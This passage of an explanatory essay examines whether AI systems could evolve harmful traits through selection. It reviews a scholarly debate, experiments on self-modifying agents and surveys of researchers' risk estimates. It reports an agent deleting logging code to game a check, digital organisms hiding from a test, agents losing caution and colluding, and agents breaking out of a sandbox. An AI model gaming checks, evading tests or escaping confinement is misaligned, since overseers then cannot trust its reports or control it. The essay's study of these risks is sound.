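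His account also describes the training of a model better than what people do with it afterwards. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects whole agents, though by their test scores. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompts, skills and memory during one continuous run. If people or programs then copied the agents that had revised themselves most successfully, selection would act on the whole agent, even though gradual adjustment had produced the model inside it.

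### AI that directs its own evolution

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would return even if humans lost control. They suggest that a superintelligent AI would plan its own improvement and have no reason to submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. The Effective Altruism Forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right* argues, however, that even if such an AI could write any code it liked, some of that code would still end up with more copies than the rest. This is true almost by definition, but it does not show how strong the selection would be or whether it would favour anything harmful.

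Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model the planned kind of evolution. Each member of a lineage chooses between two actions, and the environment determines which of them allows it to reproduce. If one action succeeds with probability p and a share f of the lineage chooses it, the growth that the lineage loses, compared with the best possible choice of f, is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

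This loss is zero only when f equals p. Agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best can reduce the loss faster than natural selection does, if they learn well enough.

But the agents need some way to judge which variants are best. Suppose that p is 0.8, that f starts at 0.5 and that the agents' evaluation method wrongly scores 0.6 as best. As f approaches 0.6, the agents' scores keep improving, but the true loss settles at about 0.09, so the lineage grows about 9% less per generation than it could. Generating more variants only makes f reach 0.6 sooner.

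So foresight does not protect against a mistaken goal. However, the misguided lineage in this example multiplies more slowly than a well-guided one, whereas evolutionary risk concerns harmful systems that multiply successfully. Lo and Zhao also find that natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Their result gives developers a reason to check their evaluation methods, but it is little evidence about whether selection will make AI selfish.

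### Many breeders or an ecosystem?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the domestication argument in their April paper. Boudry responded with a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, a shorter version of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The three published their reply in July.

One of their objections is that the argument assumes central control, when nobody controls a model that anyone can download and alter. Boudry replies that breeding doesn't require central control, since medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of people making separate and often unconscious choices. Those people bred dogs in many different directions, so he thinks a variety of users makes it less likely that AI everywhere will become selfish.

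Breeding differs from an ecosystem in whether copying requires a person's decision, however many people are choosing. If a thousand hobbyists each choose a model to copy, they are all still breeders. But even a single program has no breeder if it rents a server and installs itself there. Boudry's point about variety also depends on users wanting different things. If most of them prefer whatever is cheapest and most engaging, their separate choices will favour the same traits.

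Boudry accepts that later users can undo a lab's training, but he blames the users. He notes that tobacco companies, seeking profit, made cigarettes as addictive as they could. The three authors ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC. Boudry thinks this question adds nothing, and compares it to saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people by making the dog fluffy.

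Much of this dispute is about words, since a model that evades spam filters does the same damage whatever we call the person who chose it. The distinction matters more for stopping the damage. The police can arrest a fraudster and a regulator can fine a platform, but neither measure will stop software once it can be copied without the fraudster or the platform.

### Deception

In April the three authors also cited the deceptive abilities of existing models, including hidden triggers that set off unwanted behaviour and can persist through safety training. Boudry doubts that this is deception in the biological sense. Language models learn from text by people who lie, so they produce lies when a story calls for them, just as they declare love in a romance. A moth's wing pattern deceives predators because the genes behind it spread when the deception worked, but Boudry argues that whether a language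 model is copied does not depend on whether its lies succeed. Evidence of selection for deception would have to show deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations. He says labs currently work against this by retraining models that seem to deceive.

He is right that an AI's lie in a test is not evidence of natural selection. But Müller and colleagues replied in July that their argument doesn't depend on the origin of deception, because deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. Rana and Singh add that deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist, recombine and spread.

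*The Selfish Machine* objects that an AI that hid its motives to survive selection would already have to care about surviving, so using this behaviour to explain selfishness risks being circular. Drexler's point about imitation suggests an answer. A model might pick up self-protective behaviour from human writing, without any evolution, and selection could then spread the versions that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich knew of no compelling reason to expect this behaviour to build up over many generations, since developers could respond at any stage.

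### Ability and control

Boudry disputes the worry that selecting AI for intelligence will weaken human control. He points out that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability. The programs now beat every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before.

This shows that a system can become much better at something without acquiring a desire to dominate. It is a weaker answer to the worry about ability. Skill at programming might help a program get out of a sandbox, but skill at chess does not, just as a higher milk yield does not help a cow escape. Müller and colleagues also mention a trade-off between usefulness and control. An agent that asks permission before every step is easy to supervise but slow, so its owner will be tempted to let it ask less often.

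Readers of Boudry's later essay raised a recent case in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader wrote that the system had needed no malice, only competence at optimising a path. The incident is evidence against assuming that a system with no wish to dominate will stay confined. It is not an example of evolution by natural selection, which would require the agents to leave varied descendants that competed over generations.

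### Viruses, parasites and arms races

Even if AI began to reproduce in the wild, Boudry would expect a long contest without a final winner. Computer viruses are his closest comparison. A new virus may gain a temporary advantage, and some even alter their own code, but defenders update their software long before every computer is infected. Parasites and predators likewise rarely wipe out the species they feed on. He thinks AI could kill everyone only if one system improved itself so fast that nobody had time to react, which he considers very implausible. He also expects people to have obedient AI systems to hunt down the others.

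Decades of success against computer viruses may not predict success against software that evolves. Boudry and Friederich themselves classify most viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they do not mutate. The few that alter their own code are a better comparison.

Parasites are also restrained in a way that AI might not be, because a parasite that kills its host too quickly may die before it can spread. AI systems depend on people to maintain their hardware, which would restrain them in a similar way, but only while they need the help. Extinction is not the only bad outcome either, since a disease can devastate a population without destroying it.

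Boudry himself mentions one exception, which is that human hunters wiped out several species of large animals in the late Pleistocene. He points out that those hunters were far more intelligent than their prey, whereas escaped AI would face domesticated AI as well as humans. The comparison supports his argument only if the domesticated AI is about as capable as the escaped AI and remains on our side.

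In a comment to Boudry, one reader argued that neither wolves nor viruses evolved to kill people, and that AI would evolve to kill people only if its success required it. The reader is right about adaptations for killing, but organisms can do enormous harm as a by-product, as cyanobacteria did when they released oxygen into the air.

### Precaution

Müller and colleagues base their call for regulation on the principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. They go further than the declaration by arguing that, because some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

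Boudry replies that precaution can itself do harm. He says it prolonged the use of fossil fuels where people rejected nuclear power. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Still, he is willing to consider a narrower rule against catastrophes. Even Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts some form of such a rule.

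A simple calculation separates their positions. If a measure costs C and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would cost L, then on average the measure is worth taking when

Δp × L > C

If the loss from the catastrophe would be 10,000 times the cost of a measure, the measure has to lower the catastrophe's probability by more than one in 10,000 to be worthwhile. A rule based only on the worst outcome leaves out this reduction in probability, so it can't be used to tell useful measures from useless ones. But when the potential loss is very large, even someone who thinks the catastrophe improbable may have reason to act.

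Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would probably do little harm, because few useful products need to copy themselves freely. Requiring every developer to have a licence would be a greater burden, so the case for it depends more on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the licences would help.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides agree that AI reproducing unsupervised in the wild would be dangerous and that people should prevent it. Boudry even thinks it plausible that such systems will eventually get loose, through accident or malice, and that they would then be very hard to eliminate completely.

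Müller and his co-authors disagree with Boudry about how near the risk is. In April, they asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the lineage of the COVID virus had gone through hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues answered that he had misunderstood the comparison. They meant that experts already knew the possible routes to a new pandemic and that stricter rules could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route in advance, or could do so for escaped AI.

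They also disagree about how severe the danger is. Boudry expects a lasting nuisance that defenders can contain, while the three authors think society could collapse. All four would agree that unsupervised, self-copying AI would be dangerous, but Boudry and the others would probably give very different answers if asked whether evolving AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Informed and uninformed doubt

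Some researchers doubt the risk because they have not encountered the argument for it. Natural selection requires neither life nor intention, so a researcher who might object that AI cannot evolve because it is not alive, or that nobody would deliberately build a selfish system, has not answered the argument. Zador and LeCun's reassurance does not answer it either, unless its defenders can explain why AI systems will not meet Lewontin's conditions.

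A researcher can reasonably accept all of this and still think the risk is small. She may expect people to keep control of copying, or defenders to keep pace with whatever escapes. These are predictions, so she should revise them if, for example, agents began to survive for months on servers no one had given them.

A doubt that was reasonable at first can also need updating later. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two of the founders of AI, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The author objects that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves completely without human intervention, and keep getting better at it. The self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite weaken the part of this objection about replication, but not the part about continued improvement.

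Others object mainly to the vocabulary. Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, dislikes biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineers are responsible for what they build in a way that nobody is responsible for natural evolution. A researcher who agreed with her might reject the phrase "evolutionary risk" and still work hard to prevent uncontrolled copying. Open Forum argues that the fear of self-replicating AI is an evolutionary fear, even when people who express it don't mention evolution. A survey question that used the word "evolution" could therefore undercount the researchers who take the danger seriously.

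## What have experiments with self-modifying AI shown?

Boudry and his critics disagree about what selection would do to AI systems, and experimenters have begun to test some of the disputed claims on a small scale. Their results are most of the available evidence on whether evolutionary risk is more than an analogy, though they don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Some of the experimenters also comment on how little attention such risks get.

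For each experiment, it helps to ask what varied, what later versions inherited, who or what did the selecting, and whether a harmful trait became more common. Several experiments follow a single agent, so there are no variants to select between.

### Parasites and a failed test

In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer populated by short programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Random changes alter the programs' instructions, and their copies inherit those changes. Ray set no target for the programs. When the memory fills up, the system deletes some of them, so those that copy themselves quickly tend to become more common.

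Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. They had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and therefore quicker to copy. Hyper-parasites then evolved that exploited the parasites. Müller and his co-authors treat Tierra as a case of ecosystem evolution, and Boudry agrees, though he points out that it was open only in the sense that nobody imposed a goal. The programs never left a sandbox, and the parasites harmed other programs rather than people and were far simpler than any modern agent. Still, nobody wrote the parasites, so Tierra shows that programs can exploit others without being designed to.

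Unlike Ray, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop his programs from reproducing faster, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues relate in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). He wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, which required their replication rates to stay level. Whenever a mutation occurred, his software paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them, so they looked dead in the test and escaped deletion even though they reproduced quickly elsewhere.

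Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those outside the test. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

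Hendrycks expects testers who remove openly misbehaving AI systems to be left with those that hide their misbehaviour. The same thing happened here, although the organisms could not understand that they were being tested. Ofria eventually succeeded, but he controlled the whole computer and could pause it at every mutation, which nobody can do with a model that thousands of people have downloaded. His story is also one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions, so it shows that such things happen but not how often. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what experimenters mean to select and what they actually select.

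### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the AI that companies now build, because it consists of coding agents that run on a commercial language model. Its software repeatedly picks a parent from an archive of agents, has it rewrite its own code to produce a new agent, and adds the new agent to the archive if it still works. Zhang and colleagues began with a single agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. They tested each new agent on ten coding problems that people had chosen, and gave more problems to agents that did well. Agents with higher scores were more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive always had some chance of being picked.

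A low score doesn't remove an agent from the archive, so selection happens mainly when parents are chosen. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a stricter selection rule would have discarded them.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs from Python projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the software kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder.

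The agents passed on their improvements through their code. For example, one descendant could replace a single string in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and others made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside the best agent, it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19% inside the original agent. Newer models would beat these 2025 scores, but the scores show useful traits building up over generations.

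The main runs produced no sign of malicious behaviour. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents without a fault found in the underlying model, which sometimes made up a tool's output without using the tool. The software inserted markers whenever an agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that it had faked the output. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, against instructions, so the check found nothing while the fault remained. Another agent made real progress on the fault and scored 1.67.

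Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, so the cheating agent had an advantage over the honest one. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a single case, not a trend across the archive. They had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and report that agents cheated more often when the code was visible.

In discussing safety, they warn that if the tests leave out qualities such as safety, the process could "amplify misalignment over successive generations" (misalignment is behaviour that departs from what people intended). So they had at least considered a harm that builds up through inheritance when they chose to use a sandbox. This probably counts as recognising something close to evolutionary risk, though they don't discuss AI that reproduces in the wild.

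Müller and his co-authors think the Darwin Gödel Machine is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. But its agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so people kept control of the copying. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems with more freedom, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit how they modify themselves. That ability doesn't let an agent decide how many copies of it will run. Another system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how well whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants) perform, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

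### Agents that become less safe as they learn

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves at a job. They use "misevolution" for self-modification that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They tested changes to an agent's memory, weights, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

The largest change came from memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies to reuse, while its weights stayed the same. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When it could consult these notes, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

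In another test of memory, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had received good feedback, even though they now harmed the customer or the company. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, none of the models behaved this way. But the experimenters wrote the records themselves, for only 40 cases, so the figure doesn't show how often real agents would accumulate misleading memories.

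A longer simulation of a customer service agent gives some idea of how self-modifying agents might become unsafe. The agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then suddenly got much worse around round 60. It had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

The decline was more gradual in models that changed their weights by training on tasks they had set themselves. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of two such models every ten steps over 200 training steps. Both became less safe as training went on, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful.

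The results for tools are weaker evidence of change. Each agent did two similar tasks and could reuse a tool it had made for the first. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. In about half of these the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Shao and colleagues had no earlier measurement to compare this with, so the test shows that agents reuse flawed tools, but not that flaws become more common.

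The workflow test came closest to selection. A program called AFlow generated and compared workflows over 20 rounds, and Shao and colleagues kept the one that scored best on coding problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow made three attempts at a problem and picked one. Although this seemed harmless, the picking step favoured detailed answers, so it could choose working malicious code over a harmless imitation.

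Simple remedies helped a little. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. None of the remedies for memory, weights or workflow restored safety to its original level.

### When breaking the rules pays

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied what happens when experience rewards an agent for ignoring its training. In one experiment, a small model could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7 units, or by reasoning alone, at a cost of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool costs an extra 0.5 units, so it pays for itself when

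increase in the chance of a correct answer × reward > 0.5

The tool has to raise the chance by about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, but by only 10 on a hard one. An agent that has seen only easy problems may therefore learn a habit that works badly on hard ones.

Han and colleagues trained some versions of the model to use the tool, then gave them more and more experience of easy problems and tested them on hard ones. One trained version used the tool on 57.3% of the hard problems at first but only 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the model without this training fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so it ended up more accurate than the trained version. Skipping a tool is mild misbehaviour, but the result shows that a few rounds of experience can undo a trained habit.

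In a second experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude, and each could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents who stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore increases an agent's capital on average only if it is more likely than not to succeed, which the agent can judge from the others' earlier choices.

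When four colluders were enough to succeed, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again over the three rounds. In one run, five agents colluded at first, then seven, then all eight. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often almost disappeared. Training also held up better in a separate bargaining game, where agents trained to keep to an assigned role mostly did so for all six rounds. Experience therefore doesn't always undo the effects of training, and which behaviour it rewards makes a large difference.

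### Drift and selection

Most of these results show drift in one agent, not selection across a population. (Here, "drift" means that an agent's behaviour moves away from what its training instilled, not random change in a population, as it does in biology.) The agent that lost its caution while taking notes had no competitors or descendants. The collusion game involved eight agents, but the same eight took part throughout. In the Price equation, this kind of drift appears only in the term for differences between parents and offspring, because each agent's only successor is the same agent one round later.

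The collusion game is harder to classify if we count strategies instead of agents. Agents imitate strategies that have worked, so a successful strategy could be said to leave more copies, much as fashions spread among people. But this depends on agents that can see the results and reason about them, which natural selection doesn't require.

A company can clear the memory of an agent that has drifted, but if a harmful trait has spread through copying, someone has to find the copies. Drift could also supply variation for selection to act on. If a firm copied whichever agents had become best at coding, it might also copy their loss of caution.

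Shao and colleagues write that safety research has overlooked the risks of self-modification, and Han and colleagues call those risks underexplored. Both groups are AI researchers, so some people in the field recognise a related danger and think that others don't. But their complaint is mostly about drift, so it supports only part of what Müller and his co-authors say about neglect.

### Selection in a simulated market

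Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They knew the arguments of Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller's team but thought the debate too abstract. They created populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave them arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

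Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged one unit for each token (a small piece of text) in an agent's output. The software removed agents that went bankrupt and replaced each with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about the market. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not plan or scheme.

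To break even on average, an agent had to get at least 80% of its answers right in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The original agents got about 37% right and used about 310 tokens, so a typical agent lost a little over 200 units per round in either market and would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

| Average across ten runs | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
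|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. The model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, and selection for brevity removed that working. Prompts in that market came to include orders such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from one of the original 20.

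The populations with random removal serve as a control, because repeatedly rewriting prompts might change behaviour even without selection. Accuracy rose in these populations, though the rise was not statistically significant, so the rewriting probably didn't cause the collapse in the token market. In the other market, Pilgrim and colleagues can attribute the higher accuracy to selection, but not the higher token use.

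This is the clearest demonstration so far that selection among language model agents can spread an undesirable trait that nobody asked for. It supports the warning by Müller and his co-authors that breeders may change traits they aren't watching. The experiment was a breeder scenario, because the experimenters set the rules and their software did all the copying. Strictly speaking, the agents didn't modify themselves, since a separate request to the model produced each new prompt. The harm was limited to wrong sums, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that bad agents would do less well wherever customers check the answers.

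The market that fined mistakes produced better agents, and selection can sometimes favour cooperation too. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a game of giving for ten generations, and the more successful half of each generation survived. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment had no control like the one in the market study, so it could not show whether these changes came from selection or from a bias in how the agents produced new strategies.

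### Copying without permission

In all these experiments with language models, the agents either left no copies or relied on the experimenters' software to produce them. In an ecosystem scenario, they would have to copy themselves without that software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the component skills of self-replication. In December 2025 it reported that success rates had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% for the best models of 2025. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Newer models may do better. The tests measure how close AI is to self-replication, which is one condition for evolution in the wild, but they don't involve inherited variation or selection.

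The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a security test. There is no public evidence that they left altered copies of themselves that then competed.

### The experiments compared

| Experiment | What varied | What later versions inherited | Who or what selected | Did a harmful trait become more common? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Programs' instructions | The parent's instructions | Competition for memory and processing time | Yes, parasitism, which harmed other programs |
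| Ofria's digital organisms | Organisms' instructions | The parent's instructions | Competition to replicate, plus Ofria's speed test | Yes, hiding from the test, until he changed his method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' code | The parent's code | Software, using scores on tests that people chose | No trend reported, but one agent cheated |
| Misevolution: memory and weights | One agent over time | Its own notes or weights | Nothing, as there was no population | The agent became less safe, but nothing spread |
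| Misevolution: tools | Tools that an agent made | Saved tools | Nothing, as there was no population | Unknown, as there was no earlier measurement |
| Misevolution: workflow | Candidate workflows | Parts of earlier workflows | AFlow, using coding scores | The winner refused far fewer harmful requests |
| Alignment tipping: one agent | One agent's choices over time | A record of its own results | Nothing, as there was no population | The agent became less accurate, but nothing spread |
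| Alignment tipping: eight agents | Agents' choices | A shared record of results | Agents imitated what paid, but none left copies | Yes when collusion was easy, no when it was hard |
| Simulated market | System prompts | A rewritten version of the parent's prompt | Profit and bankruptcy, under the experimenters' rules | Yes, wrong answers, but only where tokens cost money |

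## How worried are AI researchers about AI in general?

Shao and colleagues believe that safety researchers have overlooked the dangers of self-modification, but they did not poll any of them. Other people have polled thousands of AI researchers about the risks of AI, though never, as far as anyone knows, about evolution. The results still limit what a researcher could consistently think about evolutionary risk, since someone who puts the chance that AI ever causes human extinction at 1% can't put the chance of extinction through evolving AI any higher. A high estimate is less informative, because the researcher may have engineered pathogens in mind and may never have heard the evolutionary argument.

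### The greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what its team at University College London (UCL) believes to be the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team collected 165,226 names from AI papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these people. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team analysed the answers of 4,260 people, about three quarters of whom worked at universities or research organisations.

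These researchers were positive about AI overall. Only 9% thought that its risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought that the benefits were greater or that the two were balanced. When the UK's Office for National Statistics surveyed the British public in 2023, 28% thought that the risks were greater.

The team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, recalls spending a summer sorting the answers by hand. The team used 51 categories and put each answer into up to three. Malicious use was the most common, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control was a separate category, with 4.0%. Disempowerment, which the team defined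 as the loss of human agency or meaning through automation, accounted for 1.0%.

No category concerns evolution or self-modification. The coders created categories even for very rare worries. The smallest, on the lack of public involvement in decisions about AI, holds 0.1% of answers, or about four people. If dozens of researchers had written about evolving AI, the coders would probably have created a category for that too. They could have put a few such answers in other categories, most likely alignment and control. They might have put a worry like Hendrycks's, that competition would make firms choose harmful systems, under "profit-driven" development.

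The figures for existential risk, alignment and disempowerment add up to 8.4%. The true share is probably a little lower, because one answer can count in several categories, and the percentages in the full table add up to about 137. Including answers about superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) brings the total to 12% at most. Most researchers whose greatest worry is evolutionary risk would be in that group, but we have no reason to think they are a large part of it.

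### The probability of a catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking them for probabilities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues, and paid respondents $50 each. In total, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted.

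Respondents saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. The most general version asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version; their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

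AI Impacts' *FAQ* also gives the medians for the other two versions of the question. The median was again 5% for the version covering only the next 100 years, and 10% for the version about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted herself. But it seems that naming a cause can make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore raise people's estimates. A question that named natural selection could have the same effect. If a future survey finds that researchers give evolutionary catastrophe a median of 10%, we would need to know what similar researchers say about catastrophe in general before drawing strong conclusions from it.

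Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought machines that outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than half also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

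AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for the probability of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, from 1,489 answers.

The median has doubled since 2023, but this may overstate the change. People like round numbers, so few answer 6% or 7%, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. For example, if 52 out of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and the other 48 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If three researchers then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by less than two percentage points. Only about a tenth of those invited took part in the fourth survey,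 compared with 15% in 2023, so part of the difference could also come from who replied.

### Belief and priority

Newspapers have reported that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction and that hardly any of them worry about it. Both findings can be true, because AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they think extinction is, while the UCL team asked what they worry about most. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she is sure that misinformation is already doing harm.

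A hypothetical group of 100 researchers shows how the figures could fit together. Each of them answers both questions.

| Number of researchers | Probability each gives to extinction or disempowerment | Greatest worry is extinction | Greatest worry is control or disempowerment | Greatest worry is something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 25 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
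| 15 | 30% | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 10 | 80% | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The median probability in this group is 5%, the mean is 16%, and 45 people give at least 10%. All three figures are close to what AI Impacts found in 2023. Only three people name extinction as their greatest worry and five name control or disempowerment, similar to the UCL team's findings.

The first three rows are easy to believe, but the fourth is less so, because it contains 14 people who think there is a 30% chance of extinction or something similar and yet worry more about something else. Some of them might expect the catastrophe only in the distant future. Others might fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, and so have written "malicious use". And some people who type 30% into a survey probably don't believe it the way they believe a weather forecast. The results are therefore compatible, but they leave some doubt about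 how seriously researchers take the higher probabilities they give.

The two surveys also drew on different populations, so the same people might not have given both sets of answers. Neither survey could show whether researchers have come across the evolutionary argument. A question about probability would come closer to showing whether they find such a risk plausible. The UCL question, which asked about their greatest worry, would identify only those who rank it first.

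### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions came from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". In some, respondents were told to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He would also have preferred a careful analysis of each risk to a question about how much to worry.

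His point about assumptions applies to the questions about machines that outperform people, but the three versions of the extinction question contain no such assumption. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before they saw any mention of extinction.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This seriously limits what we can learn from it about evolutionary risk. One person who answers 5% may be thinking of a single superintelligent system and another of a war fought with autonomous weapons, but their answers look the same in the results.

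It is also unclear how bad an outcome respondents had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that some mentioned catastrophes other than extinction in their written comments, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. The broader wording is helpful for evolutionary risk, because the gradual loss of influence that Hendrycks predicts would count as severe disempowerment even if nobody died.

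Some doubt that people who answer 5% mean it. In one experiment, researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, nobody has repeated this result. It also argues that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The reply is reasonable, but an effect that large, even in one experiment, is a reason not to treat 5% as a precise belief.

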